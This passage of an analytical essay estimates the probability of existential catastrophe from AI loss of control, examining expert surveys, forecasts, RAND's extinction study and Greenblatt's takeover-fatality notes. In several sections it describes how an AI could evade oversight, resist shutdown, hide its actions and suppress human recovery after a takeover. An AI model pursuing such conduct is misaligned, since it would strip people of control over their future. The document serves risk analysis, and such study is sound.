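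It is tempting to set this 50% beside the essay's 35% and conclude that the essay is too low. But the second factor is a share of *all* AI-related catastrophes, and the survey asked only about existential ones. The two shares differ whenever one cause is more likely than another to do permanent damage:

share of existential catastrophes = P(L | C, AGI) × P(U | L, C, AGI) / P(U | C, AGI)

In the essay, 45% of all AI-related catastrophes are unrecoverable, and 22% of all AI-related catastrophes are both unrecoverable and due to loss of control. Loss of control therefore causes 22 out of 45, or 49%, of the unrecoverable catastrophes. This is the share to compare with the survey, and it almost exactly matches the median respondent's answer.

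The conversion also works in reverse. On the essay's figures, a loss-of-control catastrophe is about 1.8 times as likely to be permanent as any other AI-related catastrophe. So if loss of control causes half of the existential catastrophes, it causes about 36% of all AI-related catastrophes. Putting the survey's 50% straight into the formula would count the greater permanence of loss-of-control catastrophes twice, in both the second and third factors, and give a product of about 8% instead of 6%.

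This agreement is encouraging, but the survey is weak evidence. Its respondents rated their confidence at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant they had chosen their answers at random. Many worked at organisations whose main concern is misaligned AI, which may have raised the 50%. But some of the "something else" may also involve loss of control, in which case 50% is too low.

The definition of the outcome was also loose, covering any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI would have prevented if someone had built one in time. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made that clear, and one respondent remembered being unsure how to treat them. The survey is also not wholly independent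 of the essay, which took its list of what counts as loss of control from earlier work by Clarke.

### A part that came out larger than the whole

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed a much larger sample in 2023, and its results show how easily a question about causes can go wrong. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the survey, whose respondents had published at leading AI conferences. Each respondent saw one of three questions about the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The first asked how likely future AI advances were to cause this outcome. The second asked how likely human inability to control future advanced AI systems was to cause it. The third repeated the first question with a limit of 100 years.

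| Wording | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

If people cannot control an advanced AI system and it wipes them out, then advances in AI have wiped them out. The control question therefore covers a subset of the outcomes in the broad question, so its answer should be no higher. Instead, the median was twice as high. Dividing the control answer by the broad answer to estimate the loss-of-control share gives 200% from the medians and 120% from the means.

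The doubling of the median exaggerates the difference, because most people answer in round numbers and a few different answers can move a median from 5% to 10%. About 51% of those who saw the control question gave 10% or more, so the median only just reached that level. But chance is a poor explanation for the whole gap, because the difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error. A difference that large would occur in fewer than 1 in 100 surveys if the wording had no effect. The 2022 edition found the same reversal among far fewer people, with medians of 5% and 10% and means of 15.7% and 20.5%.

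One explanation is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. A researcher who thinks vaguely about "future AI advances" may have medicine and better software in mind, whereas "inability to control" suggests how a disaster could begin. Another is that some people read the control question as asking how probable extinction would be *if* humans were unable to control advanced AI. That conditional probability should be higher than the joint probability. The label on the essay's 6% contains the same confusion.

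The effect is large whichever explanation is right. If loss of control accounts for half of the risk, as the 2020 respondents thought, the control question's mean should have been about 8%, half of the broad question's 16.2%, but it was more than twice that.

The latest edition does not settle whether the reversal persists. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the broad question has risen to 10%, equal to the earlier median for the control question, with a mean of 18.3%. The mean for all three wordings together was 18.2%, but in that average, low answers to the 100-year question could cancel out high answers to the control question. About 10% of the researchers invited took part, and those at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented,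 since these companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

Wording affects answers to other questions too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists wording effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. Portfolio reports that researchers in the newest edition of the AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave the same chance to the automation of every occupation only by 2098. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was put, and were much lower after the graduates saw the odds of some other improbable events.

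### Asking for a share without distorting it

The reversal also matters for the contest question, because Open Philanthropy asked about existential catastrophe "due to loss of control". If naming that cause inflates the estimate, the panel's credences and the estimates in many of the entries may be higher than the ones the same people would have given if they had estimated the total first and then divided it up.

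Putera and his co-authors estimated the total first, which rules out a share above 100%. But naming a scenario can still affect the estimate it gets. They say that their classification, with its longer list of catastrophes without loss of control, itself suggests a larger share for these. The length of a list is weak evidence, because splitting "war" into nuclear war, deliberate arms build-ups and other conflicts adds entries without adding risk. Yet people who divide 100% among several options tend to give each of them something. This habit may partly explain the similar medians for all five scenarios in the 2020 survey.

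*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) applied the total-first approach to 241 language models. It asked each model to answer AI Impacts' broad question with a probability and then name the most likely primary cause from four options, one of which was loss of control. Such answers are better evidence of what was in the models' training text than of what will happen. The format also can't show what share of catastrophes loss of control would cause, even with human respondents. If every respondent thought loss of control had a 40% chance of being the cause and the other three options had 20% each, all of them would name loss of control, and a reader could mistake its share for 100%.

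The second factor depends on the causes of catastrophes in general, which almost nobody has asked experts about. The closest study is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), whose results the University of Queensland announced. In it, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasoning. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks among their three greatest concerns, 23.5% the centralisation of power and 22.1% disinformation. People can cause all of these with AI systems that do as they are told. "Dangerous capabilities", which 21.6% included, may or may not involve loss of control.

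This only loosely fits the essay's view that loss of control causes a minority of AI-related catastrophes. The study measured concern rather than probability, and its threshold for a catastrophe was far below the essay's. A cyberattack could easily meet it without killing anywhere near a tenth of humanity. Very large disasters may have quite different causes from large ones. If an AI system that nobody can stop is more likely than a human attacker to go on killing, loss of control should cause a larger share of very large disasters than of large ones.

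A range of 35% to 50% for the second factor is easier to defend than 35% alone, because the corrections to the tree mostly raise the figure, while the 2020 survey, converted to a share of all catastrophes, supports the lower end. Moving from 35% to 50% would raise the essay's answer to the contest question from about 6% to about 8%, a smaller change than newer forecasts make to the first factor.

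## The third factor: whether humanity could recover

A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity leaves more than seven billion people alive, and their chances of recovery depend on what they have to recover from. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three endings: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Recovery means something different for each.

Humanity could not recover from extinction, so recovery depends on enough people surviving to avoid it. Sienicki and Sienicki count extinction as complete only when the last human has died. By that definition, humanity would not yet be extinct if a few ageing survivors remained, even if they could no longer have children. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why people across the whole planet, in very different circumstances, would all fail to adapt.

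Humanity recovers from a collapse if it regains the capacity for a civilisation with a viable future, even if it doesn't rebuild today's governments or reinvent today's machines.

Repairing material damage doesn't undo disempowerment. If AI systems ran the world, the population could return to eight billion and people could live longer than they do now, without regaining any say over civilisation's direction. They would have recovered only once they could overrule or replace the systems in charge. Survivors of a nuclear war, by contrast, might be hungry but still have complete control over the little that was left.

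### The essay's tests

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* tests for collapse by checking whether any surviving group is above the minimum viable population, the smallest population that can sustain itself. It tests for dystopia by checking whether humanity has at least a 50% chance of returning to "pre-catastrophe levels" within 1,000 years.

Disempowerment can only come under the dystopia test, but the essay doesn't specify what the levels refer to. A prosperous world under AI rule has recovered if they refer to population or wealth, but not if they refer to people's power over their own future.

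The dystopia test also builds a probability, the 50% line, into its definition of unrecoverable. Suppose 100 catastrophes each leave humanity with a 40% chance of returning within 1,000 years. All of them count as unrecoverable, so the third factor is 100%, even though humanity would recover from about 40 of them. If the chance of returning is 60%, none of them counts and the third factor is zero, although humanity would not recover from about 40 of them. The chain rule requires the actual chance of not recovering, which is 60% in the first case and 40% in the second. Dropping the 50% line and estimating that chance directly would fix this.

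### Where 63% and 35% come from

For each of the 16 leaves of their scenario tree, Putera and his co-authors estimated how often catastrophes would be unrecoverable, once for those caused by loss of control and once for the rest. Out of every 100 AI-related catastrophes, their totals give 35 caused by loss of control, of which 22 are unrecoverable, and 65 others, of which 23 are unrecoverable:

P(U | L, C, AGI) = 22 / 35 ≈ 63%

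P(U | not L, C, AGI) = 23 / 65 ≈ 35%

Both rates rise with intense competition, fast progress, several leading systems and misaligned AI. The rate for loss of control reaches 80%. The rate when people keep control varies less. Even in the mildest conditions it is 20%, because Putera and his co-authors think that engineered pandemics and nuclear war would still be devastating if people used AI to make them worse. It rises no higher than 55% because they expect people who still control a misaligned system to have some way to limit the damage.

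That last reason explains much of the gap between 63% and 35%, but it applies to a faulty AI whose operators want to contain it, not to an obedient AI whose operators want to kill as many people as possible. The second kind of case is the essay's main concern. Putera and his co-authors themselves argue that someone who used AGI to start a pandemic would have a large advantage over the people trying to stop it. If so, 55% may be too low a ceiling.

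A commenter on the essay thought it overstated this advantage, because early detection, quarantine, contact tracing and rapid vaccine production would help against an outbreak that AI had made worse, as they do against any other. The commenter also doubted that AI without superhuman ability could do the most frightening things people describe. These objections are a reason to lower the 35%, which would widen the gap.

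According to the essay, its main conclusion would hold under much more pessimistic assumptions, with over 95% of catastrophes unrecoverable. The arithmetic supports this. Raising the third factor from 63% to 95%, and leaving the rate for other catastrophes at 35%, gives a risk of about 8.6% from loss of control and 6% from everything else. The risk from loss of control is larger, but not by enough to make the other negligible. Even if humanity never recovered from a loss-of-control catastrophe, the first two factors would limit that risk to 9.1%.

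### Whether 400 million people could rebuild

Putera and his co-authors claim that a 95% fall in population would be enough to cause a collapse, because the fossil fuels that people can extract without heavy machinery are running out. But such a fall would not be enough by their own test, since it would leave 400 million of today's eight billion people alive, roughly as many as were alive in the late Middle Ages.

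Analysis by a researcher interviewed in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) suggests that as few as 300 survivors could restore the population. Other estimates of the minimum viable population run to a few thousand. A disaster would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity to leave fewer than 5,000 people.

The point about fossil fuels concerns whether the survivors could industrialise again, so it belongs with the essay's dystopia test. Population size alone would not stop them. A population of 400 million would reach eight billion within 1,000 years if it grew by an average of only 0.3% a year. Starting from 300 people, it would need to grow by about 1.7% a year, which is far harder to sustain for that long. A group can therefore be large enough to survive but too small to pass the dystopia test.

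Rodriguez treated survival and rebuilding as separate questions. In 2020 she considered whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction, setting aside the chance that technology would stagnate indefinitely, and called the work a first step. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* (2022), she considered whether survivors could repeat the agricultural and industrial revolutions. They would have fewer easily accessible resources than their ancestors and much to relearn. But they would also have some of the old equipment and knowledge, and they would know that an industrial society is possible because one had existed. She concluded that they could industrialise again, though perhaps much more slowly than the first time. The 2022 study is now labelled "outdated research", so it deserves less weight than a study this detailed otherwise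 would.

Recovering "much more slowly" could mean missing a 1,000-year limit. If survivors restarted from something like the technology of 1400, and industry took about 400 years to develop from there the first time, they would need 800 years at half the original speed, which is within the limit, but 1,200 years at a third of that speed, which exceeds it.

The philosopher Karim Jebari is more pessimistic. He argues that the Industrial Revolution may have been a lucky event that would not recur, unlike farming, which several societies developed independently. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* replies that industry spread across the world within decades, so other societies never had time to develop it themselves. This reply is reasonable, but the paper calls it very speculative, and it only removes a reason for pessimism without showing that recovery is likely.

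Newer research has not settled whether humanity could recover. Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?* describes work by Celia Blanco and colleagues on how technological civilisations collapse and recover. The article treats this as a thought experiment because we are far from knowing many of the quantities involved.

All of this makes recovery from a 95% loss more likely than the essay assumes, though not certain, at least if the disaster ends. Wars eventually stop and epidemics run out of people to infect, but an AI system that humans cannot control might still be there afterwards.

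### Recovery against an opponent

Scattered survivors are safer than they look because their fates are partly separate. Suppose that 100 isolated groups each have a 95% chance of dying out, and that what happens to one has no effect on the others. The probability that they all die out is:

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

A hostile AI could make the groups' fates depend on one another. If there were a 50% chance that it would find and destroy every group, the probability of extinction would be at least 50%, however many groups there were.

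RAND, an American research organisation, studied in 2025 whether an AI could cause human extinction. The physical scientist Michael Vermeer, who worked on the study with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, not whether it would want to.

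The team thought some people would survive even if an AI set off all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks even a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. Ordinary climate change would drive people towards the poles but would not kill them all. The team could not rule out extinction by engineered disease or by deliberately heating the planet far beyond present trends, but judged that both would be immensely difficult to bring about and could not happen by accident.

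An AI would need four things to succeed:

- an objective that involves causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people to support it.

Communities would isolate themselves during a disaster that threatened the species. To prevent humanity from recovering, an AI would have to pursue them after society had begun to collapse, when the people who ran the power stations and computers it relied on might be dead.

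Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI in control could take as long as it liked to carry out its plans, because people will probably not regain control once they have lost it. This is a good answer to the difficulty of reaching remote communities, but it holds only if the AI has already secured lasting control and can maintain itself.

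Hadshar reports that some forecasters in the 2022 tournament argued that an AI would have little incentive to make the great effort needed to kill the millions of people who live in very remote places. This makes extinction less likely but does little to help humanity recover. An AI could ignore remote villages for centuries and still destroy any factory or computer network that their inhabitants might use to challenge it.

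The main reason to expect loss of control to be harder to reverse than other disasters is that an AI could work against recovery. Survivors of a nuclear war would struggle with hunger, cold and each other, but the soot would clear whatever they did. A capable AI could watch for attempts to rebuild and respond to them. It could also keep improving its technology while people were still trying to recover theirs. Since an AI can prevent recovery without killing the last few thousand people, the difficulty of killing them is very weak evidence that humanity could recover.

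### How many people a takeover would kill

Ryan Greenblatt guesses in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people then alive, and he puts the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 25%. He defines a takeover as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all power by means other than deals that they mostly honour. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

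The largest part of Greenblatt's estimate comes from industrial expansion. AI systems that built without limit could make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect. He thinks that sparing people would probably delay their expansion by less than a month and mean giving up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a slight reason to keep people alive might therefore be enough. The AI systems might care a little about people, or expect some other power, such as an alien civilisation, to reward them for sparing people.

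He gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motivation of this kind, and a 20% chance that it would fail to protect people anyway, for example because the AI systems were impatient or were racing one another:

0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68

He rounds this to 70%. After allowing for stronger motivations, and for AI systems that did not want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity and a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

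AI systems might also actively want to kill people, perhaps because of something odd that they learned in training. Greenblatt thinks this adds about 4 percentage points to the risk of extinction. The takeover itself adds about 5 more, since killing people could make it easier to seize power or to keep it. Altogether this comes to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which gives his total:

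0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

The 85% is the weakest number. A commenter on the notes agreed with the structure of the argument but put no more than 10% to 15% on AI systems caring about people even a little. He thought that if an AI did care even that much, efforts to align it had mostly worked, and it would probably not have taken over. With 15% in place of 85%, the calculation above gives only 12%, and most takeovers would end in mass death. Others are closer to Greenblatt. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%.

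This disagreement matters less for the third factor than one might expect. Greenblatt points out that people would be disempowered after a takeover even if they survived, and that the future would probably be much worse as a result. A takeover that nobody can reverse is therefore a permanent loss whether it kills a fifth of humanity or all of it. If it kills less than a tenth, it falls into the missing term. His 25% estimate for extinction is compatible with a third factor close to 100% for catastrophes of this kind.

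Joe Carlsmith originally gave a 95% probability that unintended, permanent disempowerment by AI would be an existential catastrophe. The remaining 5% covers futures in which the AI systems cooperate with people or govern well enough that little of value is lost.

### Losing control and getting it back

Greenblatt's takeover is an extreme case of losing control. The essay's definition requires only a single action that humans could not stop, and many such losses of control would not last.

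If automated armed forces escalated a war, which the essay counts as loss of control, hundreds of millions of people could die. But the systems involved may have no objectives beyond the fighting. In that case, the damage would be the only obstacle to recovery, and the survivors would be in much the same position as after a war that generals had chosen to fight.

People might also regain control of a system that does resist them, even after it had done enormous harm. If an AI depended on human workers for electricity, spare parts and new chips, it would lack the last of RAND's four requirements, and people could withhold those supplies. An AI that controlled one country's computers might be opposed by other governments whose own AI systems still obeyed them.

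OpenAI and Anthropic could both stop the systems behind the break-ins of 2026. According to Axios, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown before it could cause humanity to lose control. An AI with only some of these abilities might get out of control for a time but be unable to stop people from switching it off.

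The third factor covers only losses of control that have already killed about 800 million people, so easy recoveries from small incidents are poor evidence for it. A system that people could readily switch off would seldom cause that many deaths. In a high proportion of the catastrophes that do reach this scale, the AI will have been unusually capable or people will have been unusually slow to respond.

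Hadshar sets out Carlsmith's original estimates. Carlsmith gave about a 14% probability to deployed AI systems seeking power in unintended ways and doing more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and 5% to an existential catastrophe. These figures imply that roughly a third of the damaging episodes would end in permanent loss, and that people would correct or survive the rest. The proportion should be higher for the essay's catastrophes, because the death of a tenth of humanity is a far higher threshold than a trillion dollars of damage.

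It helps to split the third factor according to whether an AI is still opposing recovery after the catastrophe. If so, a 90% chance of permanent loss seems more reasonable than the essay's maximum of 80%. If not, the essay's own 35% for other catastrophes seems a fair guess, since the survivors' situation is similar. With half of the catastrophes in each group, the third factor is:

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 35% = 62.5%

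This is almost the same as the essay's 63%, so its figure is reasonable for someone who expects an even mixture. The result is 79% if an AI is still opposing people in 80% of cases, and 46% if it is opposing them in 20%. With the essay's other two factors, these give answers to the contest question of about 7% and 4%. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about what kind of loss of control causes the catastrophe, rather than how well people rebuild.

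### What the forecasts measure

Public forecasts seem to offer a check on these guesses. Putera and his co-authors used a third Metaculus question, on whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by at least 95%. In May 2023 the forecast was 68%. They multiplied this by the 17% chance of an AI-related catastrophe and got 12%, which they took as support for their own total of 11.7% for all AI-related existential catastrophes.

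The match is partly a coincidence. Their 11.7% is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070, but the 17% is not. Replacing the 17% with their conditional figure of 26% gives 18%, about one and a half times their total.

The forecast has also fallen sharply. By June 2026 Metaculus showed 30%, from 329 people. Multiplying this by the newer 9% for an AI-related catastrophe gives less than 3%. Most of the fall came between autumn 2024, when the figure was still 65%, and a year later, when it was 30% with 309 forecasters. A forecast that halves within about a year is not a firm basis for a factor. Even small changes in who has answered may matter, since the median was 68% with 226 forecasters and 57% with 230, though existing forecasters could also have changed their minds.

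Forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated the probability of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The table compares their median forecasts for extinction and catastrophe by 2100. The last column shows the extinction median divided by the catastrophe median.

| Forecasters and risk | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
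| AI experts, AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Best fifth of superforecasters, AI | 1.82% | 0.088% | 5% |
| Best fifth of AI experts, AI | 3% | 0.24% | 8% |
| Superforecasters, nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Superforecasters, disease | 1.8% | 0.012% | under 1% |

The best fifth, as judged by reciprocal scoring, gave extinction a much smaller share.

Forecasts for other risks support the essay's claim that AI catastrophes are unusually final. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Metaculus users also ranked AI catastrophes as the more final. In autumn 2024 they put the chance that a catastrophe would reduce the population by 95% at 65% for AI, 8% for a biological catastrophe and 5% for a nuclear one. Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* show an even larger gap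 between AI and nuclear war. As Hadshar notes, he put existential risk by 2120 at 10% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war, using a definition broader than extinction.

But humanity might recover from a 95% fall in population, and it might suffer a permanent catastrophe without going extinct. The Metaculus question counts a disaster that leaves 400 million people free to rebuild but omits a takeover that kills a fifth of humanity and subjugates the rest, so its forecast could be too high or too low as an estimate of permanent catastrophe. The tournament's extinction forecast can only be too low, because extinction is always permanent and other outcomes can be too. By Greenblatt's figures, only a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, though all of them would leave people disempowered.

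Both sets of forecasts also cover every kind of AI catastrophe, while the third factor covers only those caused by loss of control. The forecasts are therefore comparable to the essay's overall 45%, not to its 63% for the third factor. Suppose that loss of control causes 35% of AI catastrophes, as the essay estimates, and that only those catastrophes end in extinction. The superforecasters' 18% would then imply that 18 out of 35 loss-of-control catastrophes, or about 51%, end in extinction, and the experts' 25% would imply 71%, which is above the essay's 63%. These figures would be lower if some of the extinctions came from other AI catastrophes, but the tournament's small percentages do not show that 63% is too high.

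The deadline also affects the estimates. Hadshar reports that after the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction, assuming AGI by 2070, was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The experts' median rose only from 6% to 7%. Some superforecasters evidently expect that extinction, if it happens, would come after 2100, and a forecast that stops in 2100 cannot include an extinction that follows a century of decline.

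The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to measuring permanence in its 2023 study of worried and sceptical participants. The institute's Josh Rosenberg gave its definition of existential catastrophe in a reply collected in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*. Extinction counted, as did a world economy below $1 trillion a year, about 1% of its present size, or a population below one million, if either lasted at least a million years. This is far stricter than the essay's test, since a civilisation that took 5,000 years to rebuild would count as recovered. However, the participants estimated the probability of the whole sequence, not the probability of permanent loss once a catastrophe had happened. The definition also leaves out disempowerment, so eight billion people living comfortably under AI rule for a million years would not count.

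## Multiplying factors that are uncertain and related

The essay's answer to the contest question takes one line of arithmetic:

0.26 × 0.35 × 0.63 ≈ 0.057, or 5.7%

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* also applies the 26% to the other kinds of catastrophe in its scenario tree. This gives its final table, in which each figure is a percentage of the futures where AGI exists by 2070:

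| | Loss of control | No loss of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Recoverable | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| All AI-related catastrophes | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

Some rows and columns miss their totals by a tenth of a point because of rounding.

Newer forecasts support a first factor nearer 10%. If the other two factors stay the same, all four risks shrink proportionally. The unrecoverable risks fall to 2.2% with loss of control and 2.3% without it, and the recoverable risks fall to 1.3% and 4.2%. Raising the second factor to 50%, the top of the range the evidence supports, would increase the answer to the contest question to about 3%.

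But one change in the world can move several factors. Suppose safety research halves the number of loss-of-control catastrophes and has no other effect. The 9.1% in the table becomes 4.55%, and the total for all AI-related catastrophes falls from 26% to 21.45%. Loss of control then causes 4.55 out of every 21.45 catastrophes, so the second factor also falls, from 35% to 21%. The answer to the contest question halves, to 2.9%. Someone who adjusted only the first factor would get 4.7%.

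### What single numbers leave out

Putera and his co-authors used a single value for each input, not a range or a probability distribution. They warn that this rules out any analysis of how uncertainty in the inputs affects the result. They also say that using distributions might change the figures enough to overturn their main conclusion.

Moderate uncertainty about each factor can produce a wide range for their product. Suppose the first factor lies between 10% and 26%, the second between 35% and 50%, and the third between 46% and 79%. Multiplying the three lowest values gives 1.6%, and multiplying the three highest gives 10.3%. These extremes are unlikely if the reasons for doubt about each factor are unrelated, because all three factors would have to be at the same end of their ranges. That could easily happen if all three depend on a single question, such as how hard it is to control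 advanced AI.

Multiplying the averages of uncertain factors gives the correct average product if the factors are unrelated. Suppose two factors are each equally likely to be 20% or 60%. If they are unrelated, the four possible products are 4%, 12%, 12% and 36%, which average 16%, the same as multiplying the two averages (40% × 40%). But if the factors are always high together or low together, only 4% and 36% can occur, and the average is 20%.

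### Two possible worlds

The error can be much larger with three factors. Suppose a forecaster thinks she is equally likely to live in a dangerous world or a safe one. The three factors are 50%, 70% and 90% in the dangerous world, and 2%, 10% and 30% in the safe one. The table tracks 10,000 futures with AGI, half in each world. Each percentage is a share of the number above it.

| | Dangerous world | Safe world | Both worlds |
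|---|---|---|---|
| Futures with AGI | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| An AI-related catastrophe happens | 2,500 (50%) | 100 (2%) | 2,600 (26%) |
| Loss of control causes it | 1,750 (70%) | 10 (10%) | 1,760 (67.7%) |
| Humanity never recovers | 1,575 (90%) | 3 (30%) | 1,578 (89.7%) |

The correct answer is 1,578 out of 10,000, or 15.8%. The commonest mistake is to average each factor over the two worlds and multiply the averages:

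0.26 × 0.40 × 0.60 ≈ 0.062, or 6.2%

The 26% is right, but the 40% and the 60% are not. They are averages over two equally likely worlds, and once a catastrophe has happened the worlds are no longer equally likely. Of the 2,600 catastrophes, 2,500 happen in the dangerous world. Anyone who supposes that a catastrophe has occurred should therefore be about 96% sure of living there, and should give a second factor close to 70%. A loss of control makes the dangerous world more probable still, which raises the third factor to nearly 90%. With these updates the chain rule gives the right answer:

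0.26 × 0.677 × 0.897 ≈ 0.158

The mistake can also make the answer too high. Swapping the last two factors between the worlds gives one world 50%, 10% and 30% and the other 2%, 70% and 90%. Someone might choose these numbers if they think AI-related catastrophes are common only where people misuse AI, and that catastrophes from misuse are usually recoverable. The three averages are the same as before and still multiply to 6.2%, but the correct answer is now 1.4%. The same averages can therefore go with correct answers that differ by more than a factor of ten.

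Putera and his co-authors avoid this mistake between their second and third factors by estimating both for each leaf of their tree and then adding up the results. Leaves where loss of control is common therefore count for more in the chance of recovery. If they had used their 45% rate of unrecoverable outcomes for all catastrophes, they would have got 4.1% instead of 5.7%.

The link between the first factor and the other two is less certain. The co-authors' brief reasons suggest that their branch probabilities are forecasts about AI in general. If so, their second and third factors are probably too low, like the 40% and 60% in the example.

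### The multiple-stage objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than two decades, named this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His colleague Nate Soares raised it against Carlsmith's report. They object that a writer can make almost any event look improbable by dividing the path to it into many stages, giving each a modest probability and multiplying them together.

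Failing to update the probabilities of later stages is one part of the criticism. Another is that people are reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100%, even when the earlier stages make it almost certain. People may also forget that an event can happen by a route that skips some of the stages.

A forecaster who is reluctant to sound certain will underestimate the product more when there are more stages. Suppose the correct probability at every stage is 95%, but the forecaster never goes above 80%. Over ten stages, the correct product is 60% and the forecaster's is 11%, which is too low by a factor of more than five. Over three stages, the products are 86% and 51%, a difference of less than a factor of two.

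One reader of Carlsmith's draft made a broader version of the objection. Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 implies 95% confidence that none will happen, which the reader thought far too confident given how little evidence there is. Carlsmith replied that his numbers were tentative, with a range from 0.1% to 40%. He agreed that splitting a claim into stages can mislead, but pointed out that not splitting it can hide how many things must go wrong. He added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises and also framed it in terms of the catastrophe not happening.

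His reply is good. The chain rule is correct however many stages it has, so the error must come from the probabilities people put into it. The best protection is to use few stages and, at each one, to imagine vividly that everything before it has already happened. This is easier with three factors than with six or ten.

The objection also applies less to the essay's scenario tree than its four stages suggest. A chain leads to disaster only if every stage occurs, whereas every branch of the tree ends in a catastrophe, so mild competition only changes which leaf that catastrophe falls under. Adding stages would divide the leaves further without making catastrophe look less probable.

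The essay's estimates may still partly reflect the same reluctance to sound certain, since its loss-of-control share never exceeds 70% in any leaf and its rate of unrecoverable outcomes never exceeds 80%. The essay also misses one route to the outcome, because its product leaves out permanent loss without a catastrophe.

### Whether splitting a question improves forecasts

Experienced forecasters often break questions into steps, partly because people tend to overestimate the chance of a dramatic event once they have seen a sign of it. A border clash, for example, makes war seem close. Asking how often such clashes lead to mobilisation, and how often mobilisation leads to fighting, usually lowers the estimate. This helps when the original estimate was too high, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry that the same method can lower an estimate that was not.

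Direct tests are more informative. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues used AI agents in the autumn of 2025 to write 1,499 questions about politics, economics, law and other current affairs. Most of the questions had known answers by the following January. Language models then forecast the answers. On one set of questions, Bosse and colleagues compared the models' ordinary forecasts with forecasts made after splitting each question into subquestions.

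They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Splitting the questions lowered the score from 0.141 to 0.132, or about 6%. For comparison, two leading models from different companies scored 0.149 and 0.134 on the full set.

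The gain is real but modest, and the split may not have produced it. Bosse and colleagues describe the subquestions as a way to put more research into each forecast, so the models may have done better because they searched more. The questions also concerned events at most a few months away, for which the models had plenty of recent news. Nobody has comparable news about a catastrophe after AGI.

Older evidence comes from people forecasting quantities such as sales. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews experiments in which forecasters separated a series of past figures into components such as long-term trend and seasonal pattern. One computer program from 1990 guided users through this before they made a prediction, and their forecasts were significantly better than unstructured judgement and about as good as statistical methods. But sales forecasters have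 past records and can check their predictions against actual sales, while the essay's second factor, loss of control, has no past cases.

A different way to split a forecast starts from a base probability and adjusts it for each piece of evidence. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) uses this approach for AI forecasters. It works with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some number:

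final odds = starting odds × effect of evidence 1 × effect of evidence 2 × ...

This makes a forecast easy to audit, since a reader can see how much each piece of evidence moved it. But the formula assumes the pieces are independent given the outcome. Suppose the starting probability is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and two news reports each double the odds. The result is 4 to 9, or 31%. If the second report merely repeats the first, only one doubling is justified, and the result should be 2 to 9, or 18%. The essay's chain doesn't need this assumption, but whoever uses it has to work out how each factor changes given the earlier ones.

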